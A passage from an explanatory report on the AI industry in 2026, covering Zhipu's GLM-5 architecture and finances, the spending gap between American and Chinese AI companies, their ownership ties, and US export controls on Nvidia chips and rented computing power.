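Zhipu also has a convertible bond of 20.14 billion yuan (about $3 billion) due in 2027. Holders can exchange it for shares at HK$892.5 each, but they have no reason to while the shares trade near HK$320. Unless the shares recover, Zhipu will have to repay the bond in cash or borrow again, which would leave less money for training models.

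Zhipu's shares often move by 10% or more in a day, so a rise or fall in late April would tell us very little about the effect of TIME's list. 每日经济新闻 ran headlines about a fall of that size on 15 April, before the list came out, and a rise of that size on 28 May, a month after it.

There was also other news in April, when Zhipu released GLM-5.1 early in the month and DeepSeek launched its V4 model. A careful test would at least subtract the movement of similar shares, such as those of MiniMax, another Chinese model developer. MiniMax fell by more than 8% on 25 November, the same day Zhipu fell by more than 11%. Even then, one company on one date would not be enough to separate TIME's influence from chance. The list also contained little that investors didn't already know. GLM-5's test results had been public since 11 February, when Zhipu's shares rose 34% in a day.

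### How GLM-5 uses part of its parameters

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them, or 5.4%, for each token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a network, which normally holds most of the layer's parameters, transforms the list further.

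A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of these large networks with many smaller ones, called experts. The second step then works like this:

1. A small component called the router gives every expert in the layer a score for the current token.
2. The model selects the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. Each selected expert processes the token.
4. The model adds up their results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

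If the router picks experts 3 and 17 for a token x, the result is g₃E₃(x) + g₁₇E₁₇(x), where E₃(x) is expert 3's output and g₃ is its weight. The next token may go to different experts, and so may the same token in the next layer. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns an expert to law or chemistry. The experts specialise during training, often in ways that match no subject a person would recognise.

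This reduces computation but not memory use. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so GLM-5 needs about 80 billion operations per token, compared with about 1.5 trillion for a conventional model of its size. But any expert might be needed for the next token, so the chips have to hold all 744 billion parameters at once. At one byte each, the parameters take up 744 gigabytes, which is why the model needs eight large chips.

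Zhipu moved further in this direction with GLM-5. Its predecessor, GLM-4.5, had 355 billion parameters and used 32 billion at a time, according to Zhipu's model page, *GLM-5*. GLM-5 has more than twice as many parameters in total but uses only a quarter more at a time. It also uses sparse attention, a method from DeepSeek in which the model processes each token using only a selection of the earlier tokens. This matters most for long documents, where using every earlier token takes a lot of computation.

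Zhipu has improved later versions of its model without making it bigger. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu's release page, *GLM-5.3*, credits every gain to post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as programming.

### How GLM-5.4 runs some layers twice

GLM-5.4 gets more computation out of nearly the same number of parameters by sending each token through the middle of the model twice. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, gives the layout:

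| Layers | Number of layers | Passes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 26 | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| 27 to 54 | 28 | 2 | 56 |
| 55 to 78 | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Whole model | 78 | | 106 |

After layer 54, a token returns to layer 27 and passes through the same 28 layers again before continuing to layer 55. This gives the model a depth of 106 layers with the weights of only 78. The idea dates back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and Willison notes that in the same week the American company Thinking Machines Lab released a model that runs its middle layers three times.

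Looping mainly saves memory. If all layers were the same size, 28 more layers with their own weights would add about 270 billion parameters, enough to fill roughly two more H200 chips. Zhipu also saved on training by converting the existing GLM-5 base model instead of starting again. Looped models trained from scratch have tended to do worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget.

In the converted model, when the second pass overwrote the results of the first, the numbers inside the model grew with each pass, and the later layers received inputs unlike those in training. Zhipu added gates that control how much of each update the model keeps. After training, the gates limit the changes from the first pass and keep those from the second in full.

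A simple loop would also need more memory for the text. A model stores information about earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to process them again, and the second pass would need a second full cache. GLM-5.4 instead reuses the entries selected in the first pass and adds only a small cache for the latest 128 tokens. For a document of a million tokens, the model's limit, this avoids nearly all of the extra storage.

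The loop still adds computing time. Each token goes through 106 steps instead of 78, an increase of 36%, but computing time rises somewhat less because the loop reuses attention work. Zhipu has to recover the added cost through higher prices or answers that need fewer tokens.

Some evidence suggests that looping shortens answers. Zhipu compared looped and ordinary versions of a model with 30 billion parameters. The looped version did better on all five tests and used between 2% and about 15% fewer output tokens. But it was also trained with about 10% more compute, so the loop may not account for all of the improvement. Zhipu has not published the same comparison for the full model.

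The full model does not seem to save users time. Zhipu admits that GLM-5.4 tends towards "marathon thinking", long stretches in which it reconsiders and corrects its own work. In one set of outside coding tests that Maier cites, it took about four times as long as a competing model at the highest effort setting. *实测智谱GLM5.4*, a review in 钛媒体 by a heavy user of GLM-5.3-Flash, also found that GLM-5.4 thought a great deal and worked slowly. Zhipu plans to let later models vary the number of passes, so that only the harder tokens get extra ones.

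## The other seven companies and the difference in money

Zhipu raised about $4 billion by selling new shares in July. Anthropic raised nearly 30 times as much in its November share sale. The American companies on TIME's list also spend far more each year than the Chinese ones, but two of the companies outside China, Mistral and Hugging Face, are small by the industry's standards.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

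OpenAI's influence comes mainly from ChatGPT. In February the company reported 900 million weekly users and 50 million personal subscribers. In late July, less than four years after launching the chatbot, OpenAI said it had more than a billion active users, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early December it said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The December count of paying users may also include people whose employers pay.

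The true number of people using ChatGPT is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. But duplicates would have to make up nearly two thirds of the total to bring ChatGPT down to Doubao's 419 million users, and Doubao's figure is probably monthly, which makes it look larger by comparison.

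Anthropic has a smaller public profile and sells mostly to businesses, especially for programming. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion, more than half of it from businesses (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*).

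Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes partly from accounting. When a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its cut of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year came through cloud marketplaces. Without cloud marketplace sales, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $9.5 billion, slightly less than OpenAI's total. Anthropic is therefore probably ahead, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

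The two companies' losses differ much more. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it had to rent expensive computing power at short notice. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion, more than its revenue for the quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has a very large audience but is not yet profitable, and ByteDance has the same problem with Doubao.

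### Alphabet, Amazon and Meta

Alphabet makes its own models and chips, and it can offer Gemini to people through Google Search. The best recent evidence of its influence is a contract with Anthropic, a competitor. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses all the computing power. That averages more than $16 billion a year.

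Search still pays for much of Alphabet's AI work, but growth in search is slowing. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that Google's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, and that Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after publishing the results in late October.

Amazon matters more for its cloud business, which runs other companies' models, than for its own Nova models. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter, 39.3% more than a year earlier. Amazon also designs an AI chip, Trainium, so that it and its customers depend less on Nvidia. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200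 a day. That figure may include other makers' chips as well as Trainium.

Meta's advantage is the number of people who use its apps. By Meta's count, about 3.5 billion people used at least one of them each day in late 2025, so an assistant added to WhatsApp or Instagram can reach more people than use ChatGPT. Serving them all would be expensive. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Meta telling investors that Muse is "very compute-intensive to run". Meta expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

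### Mistral and Hugging Face

Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large AI models. In September 2025, investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, valued it at €11.7 billion (about $14 billion). It appeals to European companies and governments that want to run AI on their own computers without relying on an American or Chinese supplier.

Mistral's place on the list is hard to explain by money alone. Gordon reported in April that Moonshot, which TIME left out, had a valuation of $18 billion. The valuations of Mistral and Moonshot are seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but Mistral's position in Europe probably counted for more than its size.

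Hugging Face is influential because developers go there to find models. The site recorded more than two billion downloads of Qwen models alone in about the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face's valuation was $4.5 billion in August 2023, when it raised money from investors including Google, Amazon and Nvidia. That figure is probably well out of date.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Many reports gave a total of $81 billion because they left out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

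Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies that make chips or run cloud services: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of TSMC. Altogether, Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees, nearly five times ByteDance's AI budget for 2026.

The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 4 December they were at about $120, 45% above the offer price.

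Anthropic's valuation depends on which shares one counts. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of Anthropic, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.1 trillion at $83 each. Most reports gave $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares and so probably includes shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, for example to employees and holders of convertible notes. At $120 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion if one counts 13.3 billion shares and $2.2 trillion if one counts 18 billion.

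Buyers of Anthropic's shares got little control over the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

### Spending, revenue and value

The table uses an exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the US dollar, and (e) marks an estimate. The American spending plans come from Fitzgerald, and ByteDance's budget and valuation come from Caixin. The values for Amazon, Meta and Alibaba are rough figures based on share prices at the end of 2025.

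| Company | Capital spending or nearest equivalent | AI revenue | Market value or last valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion, plan for 2026 | Not reported separately | $2.5 trillion (e), end of 2025 |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion, plan for 2026 | Not reported separately | $4 trillion, January 2026 |
| Meta | $135–145 billion, plan for 2026 | Not reported separately | $1.7 trillion (e), end of 2025 |
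| OpenAI | $45 billion of cash burn (e), 2026 | $10 billion (e), July to September 2026 | $852 billion, March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $895 billion of long-term commitments, autumn 2026 | $17 billion, July to September 2026 | $2.2 trillion (e), 4 December 2026 |
| ByteDance | $24 billion, AI budget for 2026 | Not published | $550 billion, March 2026 |
| Alibaba | $17.6 billion, April to September 2026 | $2.7 billion, July to September 2026 | $350 billion (e), end of 2025 |
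| Zhipu | $318 million of research spending, January to June 2026 | $142 million, January to June 2026 | $20 billion (e), 20 November 2026 |
| Mistral | – | – | $14 billion, September 2025 |
| Hugging Face | – | – | $4.5 billion, August 2023 |

The spending column mixes different things because the companies pay for computing in different ways. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta buy chips and build data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing capacity. Adding up the column would count some chips twice, once when Amazon buys them and again when Anthropic promises to rent them. OpenAI's cash burn is its spending minus its income, so its total spending is much higher.

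OpenAI's valuation may soon change. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* reports that the company wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors have been slow to commit, even after OpenAI lowered its target.

### How large the gap is

Amazon has the largest American budget, at $220 billion. ByteDance has the largest announced or reported Chinese one for 2026, at nearly 160 billion yuan, or about $24 billion. **The ratio is about nine to one.**

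That ratio probably overstates the difference in AI spending. Amazon's plan covers the whole company, including warehouse robots and satellites, while ByteDance's budget is for AI alone. More than half of ByteDance's budget is for chips, 20 billion yuan is for improving its language models and their applications, and 5 billion is for recruitment and research. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. If that share held all year, the cloud division would spend about $143 billion, six times ByteDance's budget.

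Alibaba may also be spending more than ByteDance. In February 2025 it promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $57 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of 127 billion a year. It spent 123 billion yuan on capital projects in 2025 and 118 billion in the six months from April to September 2026. If most of this counts towards the plan, Alibaba will probably reach the total early. At its recent pace it would spend about $35 billion a year, one sixth of Amazon's budget. In 2025 Amazon spent $128 billion, about seven times as much as Alibaba, so the relative gap may have narrowed slightly.

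American companies can spend more partly because their older businesses earn more, though even they are running short of cash. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it generated in the 12 months to September. Alphabet had a shortfall of $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, on capital spending of $51.4 billion. Alibaba's shortfall in the same quarter was about $5.1 billion on capital spending of only $7.5 billion, so Alphabet evidently has far more income to pay for its data centers.

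Chinese companies also have fewer potential investors. Gordon reports that many foreign investors avoid Chinese start-ups because they are uneasy about regulation in Beijing and Washington, and that most of Moonshot's investors are based in China. American export controls also restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, even if they raise more money.

### Why small companies can have influence

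Hugging Face shows that a company can be influential without paying to train the leading models. Developers upload models there because other developers look for them there, and each new model gives people another reason to visit. Alibaba has far more money and runs a competing site, ModelScope, but its spending on Qwen has made Hugging Face more useful. Roughly two thirds of Qwen's reported three billion downloads came from Hugging Face.

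Zhipu trains its own models on a budget that is tiny by American standards. It spent about $318 million on research in the first half of 2026, a yearly rate of some $640 million. Amazon's capital spending is about $600 million a day. These are different kinds of cost, but the comparison gives a fair idea of the difference in scale. Zhipu's models still came close enough to the best American ones on some tests for TIME to choose the company.

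Zhipu can do this partly because it benefits from other companies' spending. It used DeepSeek's sparse attention method in GLM-5, and customers can run its models in data centers that Amazon and Alibaba paid for. Zhipu's example therefore shows that a company can make a successful model without paying for all of the investment behind it, but not that AI can progress without huge investment.

Meta spent $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, more than four times as much as Alibaba, yet that year Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Much of Meta's money pays for advertising systems and for data centers that will open later, so some of the benefit may come later too. Two of its largest projects, in Louisiana and Texas, are expected to cost $41 billion, and Meta won't start paying to lease them until 2028 and 2029.

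Money matters most for companies that serve a mass audience. OpenAI could not answer more than a billion people a week on Zhipu's budget, however good its model was. If training the best models keeps getting more expensive, small companies will also find it harder to stay close to the leaders.

### Ownership and supply ties

Several of the ten companies own parts of one another, sell one another's models or rent one another's chips.

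| Company | Connected with | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | Owns 14.6%, rents it computing power and sells Claude |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | Owns 13.4%, rents it computing power and sells Claude |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Agreed in February 2026 to invest $50 billion |
| Amazon and Alphabet | Hugging Face | Invested in 2023 |
| Alibaba | Zhipu | Invested in 2023 and sells GLM models |
| Amazon | Zhipu | Sells GLM models and pays Zhipu a share of revenue |
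| Meta | Alibaba | Used Qwen in training Muse Spark |

The most valuable ties are with Anthropic. Amazon and Google had put about $51 billion into the company by the day it listed, including roughly $10 billion that Google spent in the private sale. At $83 a share, their stakes were worth about $308 billion. Amazon also holds notes convertible into more shares, and converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%. It can convert them only while its stake is no more than 12%, a limit it has so far chosen to keep.

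Amazon's and Google's stakes carry no votes, so neither company can use them to choose Anthropic's directors. Their power over Anthropic comes from supplying its computing. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon over ten years, on top of its contract with Google. The two commitments total more than four times what Amazon and Google invested. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers may prioritize themselves or its competitors when computing power is scarce. They can also see some of its prices because they sell Claude through their own platforms.

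Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, said the stakes create deep conflicts of interest. But Amazon and Google have reasons to treat Anthropic well, because they earn fees from its sales, rent from its use of their computers, and gains when its value rises. Amazon reported $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. These paper gains brought in no cash for data centers.

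Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon's $50 billion was part of a $110 billion investment that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. Amazon would own about 6% of OpenAI if it paid the full amount at that price. It can therefore profit from ChatGPT, Claude or GLM, even if few people choose its own Nova models.

Alibaba has a similar position in China on a much smaller scale. It and several other large Chinese technology companies invested in Zhipu in 2023, though the current size of its stake is unclear. It also backs Moonshot. Alibaba's cloud business earns money when customers choose GLM over Qwen, so Zhipu is a competitor, a supplier and an investment.

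All the ownership ties in the table are between companies from the same country. The ties across the Pacific are Amazon's sales of GLM and Meta's use of Qwen, and both began with models that Chinese companies had released for anyone to download.

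## Where the three Chinese companies get their computing power

ByteDance, Alibaba and Zhipu have four possible sources of computing power: Nvidia chips that both the American and Chinese governments allow them to buy, chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei, chips they design themselves, and data centers rented abroad. The permitted Nvidia sales and the foreign rentals both had setbacks in the same week of November 2026. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, and a new American rule on rented computing took effect two days later.

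### What training and inference need from chips

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as inference. Zhipu trained the base version of GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 28.5 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the chips achieved 40% of that, a reasonable rate for a large run, 10,000 of them would finish in about 20 days. Failed experiments and later training stages would add to that time.

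Those 10,000 chips also have to work together. Each handles part of the model or part of the data, and they exchange results at every step, so slow links leave chips idle. Training also takes much more memory than inference, because the chips must store both the weights and pending changes to them. *GLM-5* describes how Zhipu's engineers worked around these limits by dividing the pending changes among many chips, moving intermediate results into the servers' ordinary memory, and timing transfers to overlap with calculation.

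Inference depends more on memory. A group of eight H200s can hold a complete copy of GLM-5 and answer questions without communicating with other groups. But it has to read about 40 gigabytes of weights to produce a token for one user, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

Inference can require a great deal of computing power. ByteDance's models processed over 180 trillion tokens a day in June. If each token took as much arithmetic as one in GLM-5, one day's use would need about twice as many operations as GLM-5's whole base training. Many of ByteDance's models are probably smaller, so the true figure may be well below that.

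A company short of training chips can wait, run fewer experiments, train a smaller model or train in another country, and its users may not notice the shortage for months. A shortage of inference chips affects users the same day, with millions getting slow answers or reaching a usage limit. However, inference can run on a mixture of weaker chips, because each group of chips works separately.

Reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks, needs computing both to run the model (inference) and to update it. Zhipu ran more than a thousand practice attempts at once on one set of chips and updated the model on another. Chips suitable only for inference can therefore still help train a model.

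### American export controls in December 2026

American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Until January 2026, the American government normally refused licences to sell such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders, and shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An American laboratory must also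 test samples from each shipment.

The rules depend on a company's ownership as well as its location. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world since November 2023. The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies abroad. A ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore find it harder to get an H200 than ByteDance would in Beijing, at least under American law.

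Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the November rule, describes the newest restrictions, which appear in the last two rows of the table.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | American position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | The government reviews each application. |
| Buy Blackwell chips for use in China | The government normally refuses. |
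| Buy H200s or better for its own data center abroad | The government normally refuses. |
| Rent many advanced chips abroad | The data center's suppliers need a licence to send it the chips. |
| Have a foreign factory make its own advanced chip | The factory must presume that the chip is restricted, and now has fewer ways to show otherwise. |

### The Entity List and the Pentagon's list

Zhipu faces an extra obstacle because the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The list names foreign organisations that the government considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending Zhipu goods, software or technology covered by American export rules now needs a licence, which the government normally refuses. The restriction covers many ordinary products as well as AI chips.

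The Entity List does not forbid Americans from buying from Zhipu, so Amazon's revenue-sharing deal can continue. But the listing probably limits whose chips Zhipu can rent. Under the January rule, companies that receive H200s must block remote access by parties that the export rules prohibit. Alibaba, for example, probably could not let Zhipu train a model on Alibaba's licensed H200s.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted ones, but then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Unless the department prolonged the suspension, Zhipu can no longer avoid the restrictions by buying through a new subsidiary.

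The Pentagon keeps a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies. It told Congress in late 2025 that Alibaba belonged on it, and in February 2026 it published a version that included Alibaba but quickly withdrew it. Alibaba denies being a military company, and its formal status since the withdrawal is uncertain. A listing would bar the Pentagon from signing contracts with Alibaba and, from mid-2027, from buying Alibaba's products through other suppliers. It would not stop Nvidia from selling chips to Alibaba, though it might deter investors and American customers with military contracts.

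### Nvidia chips bought with permission

The H200 agreement led to many approvals but few chip deliveries. The entries below for May and 6 November come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. The July entry comes from *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026), the August entry from *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), and the 17 November entry from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

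| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The United States began reviewing H200 applications case by case. |
| May | Reuters reported that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. |
| July | An American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences. |
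| 6 November | Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. |
| 17 November | Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. |

Beijing was at least as big an obstacle as Washington. It wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In July, officials reportedly told them they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference. According to James, ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed up to 100,000 H200s, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong may have been a convenient place to keep them, because American export rules treat it as part of China while Beijing treats it separately from the mainland.

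The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would be only $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan on China's unofficial market a year ago, or about $37,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Nvidia's sales would amount to about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia may have recorded other sales under the countries where server makers are based, or the two anonymous sources for the stockpile may have overestimated it.

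One of Reuters' sources said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. That is enough to train a model like GLM-5, but far too few to run a service as large as Doubao. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why shipments had stopped or whether they might restart.

The RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, may matter more for inference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of these cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. The total is about one and a half times ByteDance's AI budget for 2026. It is unclear how many cards each company ordered or how many have arrived.

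Chinese buyers also get chips through middlemen. By late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. These prices are evidence of a shortage, but Reuters did not identify the buyers, so the prices are not evidence that ByteDance, Alibaba or Zhipu smuggled chips.

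### Data centers rented abroad

Until November a Chinese company could get around much of this by renting. If a Malaysian company owned a data center full of Blackwell chips, ByteDance could send its training data there over the internet and download the finished model. The chips never entered China, and no Chinese company owned them.

The November rule targets this arrangement. Its purpose is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows that the center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent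 in China. That threshold equals about 760 H200s. Sites count together if their owner runs them as one system.

The threshold should restrict training much more than inference. At the rate assumed above, 760 H200s would take almost nine months to complete GLM-5's base training, but they could run 95 copies of the finished model. A Chinese company could still serve a modest number of foreign customers from a data center below the threshold.

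Data centers that already provide more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that miss the deadline risk "future export restrictions", which could cut off their access to new American chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned companies are exempt. The public can comment until 19 January. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

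The three companies do not disclose how much computing power they rent abroad, but the total for all Chinese customers is probably large. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even the low figure is nearly twice ByteDance's AI budget.

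Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened abroad. It doesn't describe the signs or name the models, so it is weak evidence about any one company. But renting would be an obvious way to use chips that China cannot legally import.

### Chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers

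Chinese chips are the source of computing power that is hardest for Washington to cut off. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to run on seven Chinese platforms: Huawei's Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. ByteDance has gone further, using Chinese chips for the largest stage of training its Seed-OSS models.

Most AI software already works on Nvidia's chips, but moving a model to another maker's chips takes a lot of engineering. To fit GLM-5 onto one Huawei Atlas 800T A3 server, Zhipu compressed the experts' weights to 4 bits each and used 8 bits for most of the rest. It also wrote special programs for sparse attention and combined 13 small operations into one. Each of the other platforms needs its own adjustments.

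Zhipu claims that a single Chinese server now performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters" and halves the cost of processing long texts. It does not name the foreign chips, so its claim cannot be used to compare one Huawei chip with one H200. AsiaOne reports that Chinese chips have yet to match some of the H200's capabilities, particularly for training with Nvidia's software.

American controls also cover the machines that make advanced chips, which limits how many of these chips Chinese factories can produce. James argued in August that the H200 may have arrived too late, because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. But H200 server prices had tripled by October, which suggests that Chinese chips had not satisfied demand. None of the three companies publishes how many Chinese chips it owns.

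### Chips of their own

Alibaba is well ahead of ByteDance and Zhipu in designing chips. On 22 September, its chip division, T-Head, announced the Zhenwu V900, a chip for both training and inference. According to *平头哥发布新一代AI芯片真武V900，明春上市* (赵, 2026), the V900 has 216 gigabytes of memory and links that carry 1,200 gigabytes a second between chips. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and 900 gigabytes a second.

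The extra memory would be useful for very large models, such as the 10-trillion-parameter Qwen model on Alibaba's roadmap. At one byte per parameter, its weights would need the memory of 47 V900s or 71 H200s.

*Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (Downing, 2026) points out that Alibaba has not published the V900's processing speed. The company calls it the most powerful AI chip in China and says it performs three times as well as its predecessor, the M890, but neither claim allows a comparison with Nvidia's chips. Alibaba also says that a cluster could contain 500,000 V900s. That is a design limit, since mass production and sales are not due to start until the first quarter of 2027.

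For now, Alibaba relies on the M890. 赵 reports that large M890 systems are already widely used and have run Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, each of which has more than 2 trillion parameters. More than 650 business customers have used Zhenwu chips. Alibaba expects shipments to rise sharply but gave no number.

Reuters reported in February that ByteDance was developing an inference chip and discussing production with Samsung, but ByteDance called the information inaccurate. If the report is right, the November rule could be an obstacle, because it makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. Zhipu reportedly plans a chip too, but that gives it no computing power yet.

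### Did Zhipu train GLM-5 on Huawei chips?

Some news reports state that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips, while others say only that the model runs on Chinese ones. Zhipu's technical report clearly supports the second claim. **The first is unproven, and the word "entirely" is probably wrong.**

*GLM-5* does not name a chip in its section on training infrastructure. It discusses Huawei in a later section on adapting the model to Chinese hardware, but the techniques there, such as compressing the weights and scheduling users' requests, are for inference. Zhipu also writes that it adapted GLM-5 to Chinese chips "from the first day", which readers could easily mistake for a claim about training.

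Two details suggest that Zhipu used Nvidia chips for at least some of the reinforcement learning. Its engineers replaced a component written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, because it made training collapse after a few steps. Huawei's chips do not run CUDA. The engineers also generated practice answers in an 8-bit format called FP8, but used other formats, INT8 and INT4, on Huawei's server.

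Neither detail shows which chips Zhipu used for base training, a separate and very large stage. It could have used Huawei chips, Nvidia chips bought before January 2025, rented machines or a mixture. In January 2026 it said it had trained a smaller model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware, and some reports may have confused the two models.

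## How good the Chinese models are and how much they owe to American ones

According to AASTOCKS's summary, TIME justified including Zhipu by saying that GLM-5 had beaten Gemini 3 Pro on certain tests and come close to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in coding and agent tasks. Independent tests from February 2026 broadly support these claims. But by late October, Zhipu's best tested model was far behind the American leaders on a harder set of tests. By then, American security agencies had also accused both Zhipu and Alibaba of training their models on the outputs of American ones.

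### GLM-5's scores in February

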